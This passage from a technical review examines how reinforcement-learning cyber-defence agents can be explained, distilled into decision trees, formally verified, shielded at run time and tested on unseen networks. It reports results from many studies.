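The methods so far examine a finished policy. Goel, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Black Box*, instead follow agents as they learn. Their agents are attackers in CyberBattleSim, a Microsoft simulator, on networks of 12 to 500 nodes. One layer of the analysis compares behaviour early in an attack, when the agent controls few machines, with behaviour later on. The other tracks the estimated value Q of each action and the temporal-difference error

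δ = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

which measures how far a step's outcome differed from the estimate. A burst of large errors followed by recovery suggests that the agent is adapting, while errors that stay large suggest unstable learning.

The analysis showed that replaying surprising experiences more often, a common way to speed up learning, could make learning worse on large networks. Reward curves did not reveal this problem. Goel and colleagues expect the method to extend to defenders, but their experiments cover only attackers and they have not tested it with practitioners. The method mainly helps developers, since buyers rarely receive training logs.

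A more ambitious idea is to reward the agent for being explainable. Phan and Bauschert (2026), in *DeepXplain*, train a defender on a test network of office machines. One explanation identifies the processes, files and connections that point to an attack, and another measures which inputs most affect the chosen action. Training maximises

J = J_RL − λ₁ · L_align + λ₂ · Conf

where J_RL is the ordinary PPO objective, L_align is the squared distance between the two explanations, and Conf is a confidence score for them. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ are 0.1 and 0.05.

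The defender stopped 89.6% of attacks before they reached their late stages, compared with 84.7% for the same design without explanations. Confidence rose from 0.71 to 0.86, but this is weak evidence because training rewards confidence directly. In addition, 40% of the score depends on how much of the important evidence the explanation keeps, and this part is always high because the method keeps at least 90%. A deletion test is more informative. It checks whether removing the evidence named in the explanation makes the model less sure of its prediction, and the score on it rose from 0.62 to 0.79. The two explanations could still agree on the wrong evidence, since both come from the same system. *DeepFaith* (2026), a follow-up from the same group, acknowledges that the explanations remain machine-centred and do not directly help analysts communicate.

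*Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) uses explanations to help decide when to refer a decision to a human operator. The system pairs a policy that looks for threats with a more conservative one. It calculates a score from the quality of the explanation, the strength of the evidence and the agreement between the two policies, and refers the decision if the score is low. Its false-positive rate was 1.8%, compared with 8.4% for the best of three alternatives. However, the test used a recorded dataset, so the defender's actions could not change what happened next.

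### Whether explanations help people

Many explanation methods rest on the assumption that a person who finds an explanation clear understands the agent. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested this with 100 members of the public in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man with different goals, including losing a life quickly, and asked participants to identify each agent's goal from an explanation.

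| Explanation | Correct answers | Self-rated understanding (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment from training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of coming rewards | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

People felt they understood the description of the next action almost as well as the video, but they were right about half as often. Those who were very confident in an answer based on the description were right only 21% of the time, while guessing would give 25%. Plant engineers with proper training might do better, but their own ratings would be an unreliable way to find out.

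Other studies with games and driving tasks also had mixed results. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019), a study with 124 participants, found that people understood an agent significantly better than a control group only when they had both a saliency map and a chart of predicted rewards. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) showed people pictures of how a scene would have to change for the agent to act differently. The pictures helped them recognise the agent's strategy but not choose the right agent for a task. *ACTER* (2024) showed non-experts how different earlier actions could have avoided a car crash, but this did not help them diagnose or correct the failure.

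The closest evidence from security concerns an intrusion detector for drones, which classifies traffic but does not choose responses. Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, asked 57 people with some experience of AI to check 20 of the detector's verdicts, six of which were wrong. Their accuracy was 62% without explanations, 74% with a dashboard of explanations and 71% with a chatbot that presented the same evidence. Accepting every verdict would have scored 70%. When the detector was wrong, people whose first judgement was correct kept it 57% of the time without explanations, 29% with the dashboard and 11% with the chatbot. Explanations like these could therefore make operators less likely to catch a bad policy.

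The case for explanations is stronger when developers use them to look for faults. An explanation that covers only part of a policy can still expose a gross error, such as a defender that spends half its time on useless removals. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2023) report in *AIRS* that their explanations of security agents helped to offset failures and identify badly designed rewards. Developers therefore have good reason to inspect every policy, but an inspection that finds no faults covers only the situations examined. Stronger assurance requires a policy simple enough to read in full, or a formal check of its behaviour.

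Operators should test an explanation tool on policies with known faults. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025), 167 analysts worked through a queue of emails, but the agent made no mistakes on them, so the trial could not measure its effect on trust or diligence. *ASQ-IT* (2023) created faulty agents by joining two trained ones, so that behaviour changed after a trigger event. A plant could do the same with a defender that stops protecting one controller after a software update. It would give some operators the explanations and others only the action log, then compare the share of each group that finds the fault. If explanations raised that share from 40% to 70%, detecting the difference with 80% power would take about 40 people per group, compared with 13 participants in total in the *ASQ-IT* study.

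## Extracting readable rules and verifying them

A policy network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, built for MiniCAGE's 78 inputs and 53 actions, would have about 100,000 weights, which nobody can read as rules. Feature attribution shows which inputs mattered in particular decisions. Distillation trains a simpler model, usually a decision tree, to copy all of the policy's choices. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests that ends in an action. One for the tank plant might reset the workstation if its traffic is more than twice the usual level and it has more than three failed logins in ten minutes, and otherwise wait. An engineer can object to a rule like that, and a program can check it against every allowed input.

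### Copying a policy into a tree

The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the trained network for many episodes and record each observation with the action the network chose.
2. Fit a decision tree that predicts the action from the observation.
3. Run the tree in the simulator, look up what the network would have chosen in each situation the tree reached, add those choices to the data and fit the tree again. Repeat this several times.
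4. Prune the branches that make little difference.
5. Measure the agreement rate on observations that played no part in the fitting, and the tree's own return over full episodes.

The usual algorithm for fitting the tree looks for tests that separate the actions cleanly. Suppose 100 recorded observations contain 80 waits and 20 resets. Gini impurity, a common measure of how mixed the actions are, is 1 − Σpₖ², where pₖ is the share of each action. Here it is 1 − 0.8² − 0.2² = 0.32. A test on failed logins might split the observations into a group with 75 waits and 5 resets and another with 5 waits and 15 resets, which lowers the weighted average impurity to 0.17. The algorithm tries every available test, keeps the one that lowers impurity most, and repeats the search within each group.

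The third step is needed because the tree's mistakes can lead to situations that the network never got into, such as an intruder on three servers at once. The original data contain no examples of what to do there, so the tree is likely to make another mistake. VIPER, a method that Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama published in 2018, collects data in this way and also gives more weight to situations where a wrong action would do more harm.

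For the fourth step, Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, remove the nodes the tree uses least, run the shortened tree and keep each cut only if the return stays high enough. They limit the loss from each cut and the total loss, and they warn that some rarely used nodes are crucial. They tested the method on ten standard control tasks, such as landing a simulated spacecraft. In one landing task, the tree averaged 236.5 points with 1,024 leaves (end points), 137.9 with 116 leaves and 206.4 with 32. Scores varied so much between episodes that some of this pattern may be noise. On two harder tasks with simulated robots, the trees earned only about half of the network's return even before pruning.

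Pruning by average return is risky for a defender. If a branch stops an attack that occurs once in 500 episodes and reduces the return by 50 points when it succeeds, cutting that branch lowers the average return by 0.1 points, which is far too little to notice in a benchmark as noisy as CAGE 4. The pruning test should include enough episodes of each known attack and compare the worst episodes as well as the average.

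### What the agreement rate leaves out

A decision tree that agrees with the network on 95% of steps can still differ from it in almost every episode. Over 500 steps, it would disagree about 25 times on average. If the disagreements were independent, the chance of having none in an episode would be 0.95⁵⁰⁰, or about one in 140 billion. Even with 99.9% agreement, 39% of episodes would contain at least one disagreement.

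Many disagreements are harmless, such as which of two identical machines gets a decoy, but others decide the outcome. If a neural network waits in 98% of steps and resets a computer in the other 2%, a tree that always waits agrees with it in 98% of steps but never removes an intruder. Testers should report agreement separately for each action and for the situations that matter most, such as the steps just after a break-in.

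In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) used decision trees to copy the neural network policies of simulated drones that work together to reach targets on a grid. The trees matched the networks 97.9% of the time. Of the disagreements, 68% occurred when a drone had at least three others in communication range, and only 7% when another drone was close enough for a collision to be likely. The trees had nearly the same collision rate as the networks, but differed more on tasks that required coordination.

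A perfect agreement rate can also be misleading, because a tree always outputs the same action for the same observation, while many policies sample their actions. KEEP, the CAGE 4 defender, scored much worse when it always took its most probable action, so a tree that matched that action at every step would presumably score just as badly.

### A tree that controls a power grid

*Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (Dmitruka and Freivalds, 2026) applies distillation to infrastructure, though not to cyber defence. The agent prevents overloads by changing how lines, generators and loads connect at substations. The simulated grid has 14 substations, 20 lines, 6 generators and 11 loads, and the agent has 219 possible actions. Dmitruka and Freivalds trained a PPO network, recorded its choices whenever a line was above 85% of its limit, and fitted a decision tree and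 a random forest, which combines the votes of many trees, to those choices. They ran each controller for 100 new episodes of up to three weeks, in five-minute steps.

| Controller | Nodes | Agreement with PPO | Mean reward | Episodes that lasted three weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | – | – | 1,821 | 3 |
| PPO network | – | – | 4,530 | 37 |
| Decision tree | 199 | 78.3% | 5,584 | 59 |
| Random forest (100 trees) | 190,628 | 63.3% | 5,581 | 59 |

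The tree has 100 leaves and is 18 levels deep. It did better than the network it copied, even though it disagreed with the network's preferred action in more than a fifth of the test cases. The forest agreed even less often and did just as well, so the agreement rate was a poor guide to performance in this case.

Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest that the network had not finished learning and sometimes picked poor actions at random, while the tree always took the same action in a given state. They did not report a run in which the network always took its most probable action, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from distillation. The task may also have been easy to compress. The network mostly chose between two actions, and one leaf near the top of the tree assigns the same action to 89.6% of the samples. A hand-written rule that used only those two actions would have been a useful baseline.

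The tree is also a poor explanation of the network. The network relied mainly on how heavily loaded the lines were, while the tree relied mainly on how the substations were connected. An engineer who read the tree could therefore draw the wrong conclusions about the network.

The tree briefly pushed a line above 120% of its limit in one episode that it completed. The simulator allows short overloads, so the reward barely reflected the problem. Dmitruka and Freivalds did not formally verify the tree, and they describe it as a candidate controller that would still need independent safety limits.

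### When a tree stops being readable

Larger trees usually copy a network more closely. In the drone study, trees with a maximum depth of 10 agreed with the networks 91.2% of the time. Raising the maximum depth to 15 increased agreement to 97.9%, with about 1,800 internal nodes per tree. Raising it to 20 added only 0.4 percentage points of agreement but increased the number of internal nodes to about 4,200.

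Anyone can still follow a single decision in the 1,800-node tree, because it involves at most 15 tests. But if an engineer needed five minutes to judge each leaf, reviewing the whole power-grid tree would take about eight hours, and each drone's tree would take about 150. By the end, the engineer would probably have forgotten the early branches. Farooq and Iqbal treat the full trees as input for verification software and suggest that human auditors read extracts of 8 to 15 nodes that lead to likely collisions. Reading extracts is practical, but it covers only the dangers that the auditor thought to look for.

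There is no established size limit for a readable tree. Ringer and Tokic measure readability by the number of leaves, but they did not test this measure with people and acknowledge that a large tree with familiar inputs may be easier to understand than a small one with obscure inputs. A plant could test whether its own engineers understand a tree by asking them to predict its actions in new situations or find a deliberately inserted fault.

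The choice of inputs also affects accuracy. With the drones' raw observations, the trees reached only 78.2% agreement. The rest of the agreement came from 50 hand-designed inputs, such as the distance to the nearest target. A defender's tree might use the number of alerts on a host in the past hour, which would also give it some memory. Some policies are hard to copy even with good inputs. Nyberg and colleagues found that a simple tree tied to specific machines could not fully represent their graph-based policy.

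### Proving that a rule holds

Formal verification replaces sampling with a search that covers every allowed input. Suppose a plant has two redundant controllers, A and B, and needs at least one of them. The defender must never reset both at once, so it must not reset A while B is restarting, or the reverse. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, define such a property by a set of inputs X and a set of forbidden outputs Y. Here X contains every observation in which B is restarting, and Y contains the action "reset A". The policy f violates the property if

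there is an x in X for which f(x) is in Y

A second check swaps A and B. If the agent also has an action that resets everything, that action belongs in Y in both checks, and the property must also rule it out when both controllers are running.

This search is easy for a tree. For each leaf that resets A, the verifier checks whether an observation with B restarting could reach it. Suppose one leaf resets A whenever A has more than three alerts and traffic has doubled. Nothing on the path to that leaf tests B's status, so the verifier reports a violation and gives an example. An engineer can add the missing test and repeat the check, whereas a neural network would usually have to be retrained.

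The check covers one decision at a time. It does not prove that the plant will always have a working controller, because B could crash just after A begins to restart. A proof about a whole episode also needs a model of the plant, its users and the attacker, and any errors in that model carry over to the proof. The check also does not show that the defender protects the plant well, since a defender that always waits would pass.

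Farooq and Iqbal verified behaviour over whole episodes by converting their trees into a probabilistic model and analysing it with PRISM, a program that calculates the probability of events in such models. The five-drone team met 16 of 18 requirements, including all five for safety. Its calculated chance of a collision in a 200-step episode was 0.3%, against a limit of 1%. To keep the problem manageable, they analysed the drones in pairs and estimated how the others would behave from 1,000 simulated runs. For seven drones, they give the worst-case error from these estimates as 1.68 percentage points. This error alone exceeds the 1% limit, although they write that the total would still be well below it.

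A proof about a tree covers the original network only if the operator deploys the tree in the network's place. If the two disagree in a fraction ε of steps over an episode of H steps, Farooq and Iqbal show that

p(network) ≤ p(tree) + H · ε

where p is the probability of a safety violation. With 97.9% agreement and 200 steps, the limit is 0.003 + 200 × 0.021, or about 4.2. No probability can exceed 1, so this guarantees nothing. To guarantee a collision rate below 1%, the agreement rate would have to be above 99.996%. The researchers therefore ran the original networks for 10,000 episodes and measured a collision rate of 0.2%. That is useful evidence, but it comes from sampling, and they could have collected it without a tree.

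### Verifying the network directly

Software can also verify a neural network without a tree. It calculates bounds on the network's outputs over a whole range of inputs and splits the range if the bounds are too loose. Suppose a tiny network has one input x between −1 and 1, and its score for waiting exceeds its score for resetting by

m = 1.5 − max(0, x) − max(0, −x)

Each "max" term lies between 0 and 1, so a quick calculation puts m between −0.5 and 1.5, which does not rule out a reset. If the verifier splits the range at zero, one of the two terms is always 0 in each half, so m is at least 0.5 and the network always waits. But each split can double the number of cases, and in the worst case the work grows exponentially with the size of the network.

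Tools for verifying neural networks have become powerful. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in the other 1,182. The largest network had 138 million parameters.

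Results for large networks usually cover only small changes to a known input, such as slightly altered pixels in one photograph. One benchmark covers every state of some simple control systems, but its networks have only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs. The competition's power-system problems involve up to 680,000 parameters but test only variations around a known pattern of demand. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) describes networks of more than a few million neurons as a remaining challenge. Most learned defenders are far smaller than that, so covering a wide range of inputs is likely to be harder than handling the size of the network. The tools can also be wrong. The competition's fourth-placed tool gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, so important proofs are worth checking with a second tool.

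Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, verified small agents that manage video streaming and network traffic over wide ranges of inputs. They compare two copies of the same policy π, one of which receives a slightly different input:

f(π(x), π(x + s)) ≤ d for every allowed x and s

Here s is the change in the input, f measures the change in the action and d is the largest acceptable change. For a video agent, the property might be that a faster connection never leads to much lower picture quality. For a defender, it might be that more alerts on a host never lead to a milder response.

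The method checks every forbidden pair of actions separately. This is manageable for the video agent, which has six actions and 25 inputs, but CAGE 2 has 145 actions and up to 20,880 ordered pairs. If every check ran to the ten-minute limit that Zangooei and colleagues used, checking all the pairs one after another would take 145 days. Grouping the actions by type would reduce the number of checks.

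Memory and random action selection, both common in learned defenders, make direct verification harder. If a policy takes the last ten observations as input, the verifier can treat them as one long observation. A recurrent network instead carries an internal state, and Marzari and colleagues list determining which internal states can actually occur as an open problem. A policy that samples its actions normally gives every available action a nonzero probability, so it can't satisfy a rule that an action must never be taken unless something else removes that action.

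### Blocking forbidden actions at run time

A shield is a separate program that checks each proposed action and replaces it if it breaks a rule. It works with any policy, including one that nobody can read or verify. Ghanem (2026), in *Adaptive Dynamic Security for Operational Technology Against AI-Powered Attacks*, proposes one for industrial sites. The policy π proposes an action based on its belief b about the plant, and the shield Σ approves or rejects it:

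executed action = π(b) if Σ(π(b), b) = 1, and a_safe otherwise

The fallback a_safe might change nothing or only increase passive monitoring. The shield forbids active scans of fragile PLCs and unauthorised changes to safety systems. It also blocks changes to network segmentation during an emergency unless staff have approved them in advance. Ghanem argues that a penalty in the reward only discourages unsafe actions, so the hard limits belong in a shield that is simpler and more cautious than the policy.

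The shield's weak point is that it checks the belief about the plant's state rather than the state itself. Suppose a shield allows a reset of controller A when it is at least 95% sure that B is running. If B is actually down in 2% of those cases and the defender resets A ten times a month, the plant will lose both controllers about once every five months. An intruder could cause this deliberately by falsifying B's status.

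*Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) uses a stricter shield, which allows an action only if it is safe in every state the plant could be in. The shield doesn't need exact probabilities, but its model must include every transition that can really happen, so an unknown attack technique or an unexpected sensor failure would break the safety guarantee. The calculation also grows very quickly, since a system with only 20 states has more than a million possible sets of states. Dividing the problem into parts let Carr and colleagues handle environments about 100 times larger than earlier methods could.

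Estimating the model from data adds another risk. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that shields can allow unsafe behaviour if they treat estimated probabilities as exact. The paper's method instead uses a range of plausible models and blocks any policy that would be unsafe under at least one of them. It guarantees safety with high confidence, but only for problems where the agent can see the true state.

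A shield that blocks resets of A whenever B's status is uncertain can also allow an intruder to stay on A. Waiting is a safe fallback only if the plant can tolerate what the attacker does in the meantime.

Ghanem tested the whole system in 1,000 simulated attacks on a manufacturing site with 74 devices. The attacker reached the physical process in 3.3% of episodes, compared with 7.1% under a rule-based defence and 24.7% under fixed security controls. Every defence in the comparison obeyed the same safety limits, so the results do not test the shield. Ghanem does not report how many actions the shield blocked or whether any unsafe ones got through. He also assumed that data from the main computers was reliable, so the simulation did not cover the conditions in which a shield is most likely to fail. He names trials in live cyber ranges as the next step.

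Testers could check the shield directly by sending it forbidden commands, some with false or missing status reports, and counting how many it lets through. They would also count the useful actions it blocks. Ghanem recommends keeping the shield on during training as well. A policy trained without one may keep proposing an action that the shield always rejects, which would leave the attack without a response.

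## Testing on networks the agent was not trained on

A proof that a defending agent never resets controllers A and B together does not cover controller C, which the plant may install next year. A good benchmark score likewise applies only to the conditions tested. Zero-shot generalisation is the ability to perform well, without retraining, on networks or attackers absent from training. A defender needs it whenever the network changes faster than staff can retrain and retest the agent. Tests on new networks should keep the attacker the same, and new attackers should be tested separately.

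### Defining the test

Let D be a distribution of networks, such as everything a layout generator can produce, and let J(π, c) be the expected return of policy π on network c. The tester draws n networks for training, c₁ to cₙ, and m others for testing, c′₁ to c′ₘ. After training, the tester freezes the policy and calculates

gap = (1/n) Σ J(π, cᵢ) − (1/m) Σ J(π, c′ⱼ)

*Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (King, Bowman and Huang, 2025) similarly defines the goal as finding a policy that maximises reward on a set of test networks, none of which are in the training set.

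An agent can perform about equally well on familiar and new networks and still be a bad agent. In experiments by Ondřej and colleagues, one attack agent won 52.2% of episodes on a familiar network and 51.6% on a new one, so it lost nearly half the time on both. A large gap in performance can also arise because the test networks are harder. Training a second agent on each test network gives a fairer comparison. Suppose that doing nothing on a test network loses 600 points, the transferred agent loses 150 and a locally trained agent loses 100. The transferred agent then prevents 450 points of loss, or 90% of the 500 that the locally trained agent prevents.

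The gap above describes new networks of a familiar kind, because both samples come from D. Larger or differently structured networks come from some other distribution, and a good average over D is no guarantee there. It helps to separate four kinds of change:

| Change | Example | What a drop in score would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| New labels | The same hosts with new addresses or in a new order | The policy depends on names or positions |
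| New network of a familiar kind | Another 20-host layout from the same generator | The policy memorised its training layouts |
| Larger network | 60 hosts after training on 20 | The policy depends on the number of hosts |
| New structure | Two gateways to the control network after training with one | The policy depends on a pattern that all its training networks had |

### What a score on the training network leaves out

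A high score on the training network shows that the optimisation worked, but a defender can get a high score just by memorising the attacker's route.

In *Beyond CAGE*, Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues (2022) trained six defenders on the CAGE 2 network and tested them on three altered versions. One version swaps the names and system images of four user hosts and changes the order in which the attacker discovers machines. Another swaps the names and images of two enterprise servers. The third adds routes from the user hosts to the enterprise servers. The table shows four of the defenders. Each score is the sum of the average returns against two attackers at three episode lengths.

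| Defender | Training network | User hosts swapped | Servers swapped | Routes added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote among 37 PPO models | −57.1 | −166.2 | −172.3 | −71.2 |
| PPO trained in stages on varied settings | −69.9 | −131.9 | −132.4 | −87.6 |
| Single tuned PPO | −73.4 | −95.2 | −165.6 | −74.3 |
| Two-level PPO (action, then host) | −120.2 | −176.9 | −255.6 | −117.4 |

Swapping two servers tripled the best defender's loss. The single tuned PPO agent ranked fifth of the six agents on the training network but first after the user hosts were swapped, so a buyer who chose by benchmark score would not have picked the best agent for the modified network.

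The swaps hurt performance so much because each input bit described one particular host. Decoys in CAGE 2 also depend on the operating system, so a decoy that worked on one server was useless on the other. A simple rule that restores hosts after alerts stayed within a few percentage points of its original score on all three versions, but that score was already poor, at a loss of 823.9 points.

Wolk and colleagues consider the added routes the most realistic of the three changes, because operators usually know what their hosts are but may not know every path between them. This is reassuring, since the added routes did the least harm. Still, a plant that replaces two servers in the same month could produce something close to the second version.

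### Why a fixed-size network cannot accept another host

For example, a defender might protect a network of three hosts. Each host supplies two numbers, one for alerts and one for failed logins, and the defender can analyse or reset any host, or wait. An ordinary neural network for this task has six inputs and seven outputs. With one hidden layer of 64 neurons, it has 384 weights on the input side and 448 on the output side, not counting biases.

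When a fourth host joins, the task has eight inputs and nine outputs. The policy needs 128 more input weights and 128 more output weights, all of them untrained, so the developer has to build a larger neural network and train it.

Padding partly solves this by reserving empty slots for hosts that may be added later, as CAGE 4 does with 16 slots per subnet. But the policy learns nothing useful about a slot that was always empty in training. Each slot also has its own weights, so the policy has to learn separately for each one that an alert is a bad sign. According to King and colleagues, reordering the hosts can make such a policy no better than random.

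### Sharing one set of weights across hosts

The alternative is to apply the same function to every host. Suppose hosts A, B and C form a chain, A–B–C, and only A has an alert. A very small shared policy might score a reset of host i as

score(i) = 3 · alert(i) + 2 · (average alert among i's neighbours) − 2

and give waiting a fixed score of 0. A scores 1, B scores −1 because one of its two neighbours has an alert, and C scores −2. The softmax function turns scores into probabilities by raising e to each score and dividing by the total. Host D then joins the chain next to C, with no alert. The same formula gives it a score of −2, with no new weights and no retraining:

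| Action | Score | Probability with three hosts | Probability with four hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset A | 1 | 64% | 62% |
| Reset B | −1 | 9% | 8% |
| Reset C | −2 | 3% | 3% |
| Reset D | −2 | – | 3% |
| Wait | 0 | 24% | 23% |

Accepting a new host is easier than defending a much larger network. With 100 hosts, of which 98 are quiet and score −2, the chance of resetting A falls to 16%, and the chance of resetting some quiet host rises to 76%. Each score is reasonable on its own, but the small probabilities of resetting each quiet host add up, and training only on small networks did not push them lower. Always taking the most probable action would avoid the problem in this example, but it made KEEP's score in CAGE 4 much worse.

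Real designs learn the scoring function and use many more numbers per host. There are three main types.

In each layer of a graph neural network, as in the example, every host combines its own numbers with an average of its neighbours' numbers, using the same weights for every host. King and colleagues use two layers, so a host's score reflects only machines up to two links away. An alert on an office PC three links from a controller would not affect the controller's score. King and colleagues therefore add a summary of the whole network to every host's numbers. They build the summary from an average or a maximum, because a sum grows with the number of hosts and can cause problems on networks much larger than those in training.

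An entity-based transformer treats the network as a list of hosts, which can have any length and order. The policy updates the numbers that represent each host using a weighted average over all the hosts, and it calculates the weights from the hosts' features. This design does not use a map of the links between hosts, which helps when the map is unreliable but leaves out useful information when it is accurate.

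The third type compresses the whole network into a fixed-length summary and chooses from a short list of general actions, such as "re-image the most compromised host". Ordinary code then finds the host. TERLA, the CAGE 4 defender described in *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks*, uses a summary of 70 numbers and five such actions. If several hosts look equally compromised, the code picks the one listed first, so the order of the hosts can still affect what the defender does.

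### Results on new layouts and sizes

The clearest numbers on network size come from *Entity-based Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2024), an early study in Yawning Titan. Symes Thompson, Mavroudis and colleagues trained transformer policies on random networks of 10, 20 or 40 nodes, with a new network in every episode. They then tested one policy of each kind on 1,000 new networks of each size. The return is the share of uncompromised nodes summed over 100 steps, so a perfect return is 100. The table shows each return with the equivalent average number of compromised nodes in brackets.

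| Trained on | Tested on 10 nodes | Tested on 20 nodes | Tested on 40 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 nodes | 93.8 (0.62) | 96.3 (0.74) | 97.6 (0.96) |
| 20 nodes | 93.8 (0.62) | 96.2 (0.75) | 95.5 (1.80) |
| 40 nodes | 92.8 (0.72) | 96.3 (0.75) | 97.6 (0.96) |

The returns look almost identical, but on 40-node networks, the policy trained on 20 nodes left nearly twice as many nodes compromised as the other two policies. This difference barely affects the return because each node counts for only a fortieth of the reward. Only one policy was trained at each size, so it is unclear whether the training size or an unlucky training run caused the difference.

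The other case is the policy trained on 40 nodes and tested on 10. Its median return was as good as the others', but its worst was 16.1, meaning that more than eight of the ten nodes were compromised on average. The paper reports the standard deviation as 0.87 in its text and 7.65 in its table. The 0.87 cannot be right, because a single return of 16.1 among 1,000 good ones would produce a standard deviation of about 2.4. The mean and the standard deviation of 7.65 are consistent with about ten failures this bad among the 1,000 networks.

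The task also made transfer easy. The defender received the true status of every node but no information about the links, and it could restore any node in one step, so restoring whichever node was compromised was a sensible policy on any layout. Symes Thompson and colleagues say their results need checking in more complex simulators.

CAGE 2 is a harder setting. Sandoval, Mavroudis and colleagues (2025), in *An Attentive Graph Agent for Topology-Adaptive Cyber Defence*, trained a graph-based defender on the standard network and tested it on versions with user hosts added or removed. They compared it with agents trained separately on each version. The median results were similar, but the transferred agent's bad episodes got worse as the networks became less like the original. These bad episodes come from attacks that reach the critical server, which an operator most wants to prevent. The tests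 used episodes of only 30 steps and kept the original subnet structure.

King and colleagues tested graph-based agents in Yawning Titan, CAGE 2 and CAGE 4. In one simulated network, their agents scored more than four times as high as earlier designs and kept that advantage as the number of hosts changed. This ratio is hard to interpret, because adding 100 points to every score would turn a fourfold lead of 80 to 20 into a 1.5-fold lead of 180 to 120. Their agents also did better than earlier designs on altered layouts in the more complex environments.

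KEEP also represents the network as a graph. The number of hosts in CAGE 4 varies from episode to episode, so each of KEEP's benchmark scores covers many networks, but they are all variations on one layout. In the audit by Rice and colleagues, differences between scenarios explained only about 11% of the variance in KEEP's return. A good CAGE 4 score is therefore weak evidence of how well an agent would perform on unusual networks.

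The same caution applies to TERLA. CAGE 4 has five segments, four with up to 16 hosts and one with up to 48. A single TERLA agent, copied into all five, had an average score of −2,048 over 100 episodes. Five separately trained TERLA agents averaged −2,773, five ordinary PPO agents averaged −2,825, and the average with no defence was −6,650. This is good evidence that one set of weights can serve segments of different sizes, and pooling the experience from all five may explain why the shared agent did better. However, the shared agent had trained on all five segments, so none was held out for testing. TERLA also used a different training reward and a smaller set of actions than ordinary PPO, and even its best result is a loss about ten times as large as KEEP's.

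*Vejde* (Nyberg and Johnson, 2025) tested graph-based policies outside security, on eight general planning problems with ten versions of each. On average, the policies did about as well on unseen versions as ordinary neural networks trained on those versions. This suggests that graph-based policies can transfer to new problems when the objects and relationships are familiar. Nyberg and colleagues have since tried graph-based defenders on virtual machines. That is a harder kind of transfer and should be grouped with the tests on emulated networks.

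### When only the addresses change

Ondřej and colleagues isolate the smallest of the four changes, a new address plan. They train agents to steal data from a simulated company with 11 hosts, using five address plans, and test them on a sixth.

| Attack agent | Win rate with new addresses |
|---|---|
| Value network that reads the observation as text | 0% |
| Value networks with 12 hand-designed features | 2–3% |
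| Random valid actions | 6% |
| Meta-learning (MAML), after practice on the test network | 40% |
| Learner that replaces addresses with roles | 65.5% |
| Prompted language model (gpt-oss-120b) | 95% |

The agent in the top row had won every episode in training. Its text encoder produced very different numbers for situations that differed only in their addresses, so the policy did not treat them as the same.

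Removing addresses from the inputs was not enough, though. The agents in the second row receive no addresses, only features such as the number of services on a host. Agents of the same design won 25% to 35% when trained and tested on a single address plan. The role-based learner did far better by translating each host into a description such as "controlled host with port 22 open" and each chosen action back into a real address.

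The meta-learning agent reached 40% after playing 150 practice episodes on the test network and updating its weights, so its result is not zero-shot. An operator could not allow 150 practice intrusions into a live plant, although a simulator of the new network might work instead. The language model was not trained on any of the address plans, so it had no learned behavior tied to them. Twelve of its 13 losses came from using up its allowance of invalid actions.

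These agents are attackers, which have to discover the network as they go, while a defender usually starts with an inventory. There was also only one test network, so the ranking might differ on another.

### Retraining at each size

Some studies that report generalisation across network sizes retrain the agent at every size. In *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (October 2026) extend CAGE 2 to networks of 16, 31, 46 and 61 hosts and train separate PPO agents for each. This tests whether the training method scales, but not how an agent trained on a plant's 16-host network would perform if the network grew to 31 hosts and the agent was not retrained.

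The raw returns can mislead even as a test of scaling, because larger networks also had longer episodes. The table compares PPO with a defender that only monitors, each facing the same type of attacker.

| Hosts | Steps per episode | Monitoring only | PPO | PPO loss per step | PPO loss as a share of monitoring only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 200 | −3,199 | −588 | 2.9 | 18% |
| 31 | 300 | −5,483 | −1,054 | 3.5 | 19% |
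| 46 | 400 | −8,343 | −2,102 | 5.3 | 25% |

PPO's total loss is 3.6 times as high with 46 hosts as with 16, but its loss per step is only 1.8 times as high. Its performance declines even less relative to monitoring.

The study's main subject is how to make a trained agent protect certain critical servers that its reward ignores. Policy shaping mixes the trained policy with a second one that favours those servers:

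π = (1 − α) · π_RL + α · π_align

With α = 0.5, the agent chose an action that favoured the servers in about half of all steps at every network size. This is almost guaranteed, since half the probability comes from the second policy. But its losses varied widely. When the goal was to keep the servers available, the mixed policy lost 1,947 points with 16 hosts, well below the loss from monitoring alone. With 46 hosts it lost 11,627, which is worse than monitoring alone. It still protected the critical servers, but doing so left the rest of the network worse off.

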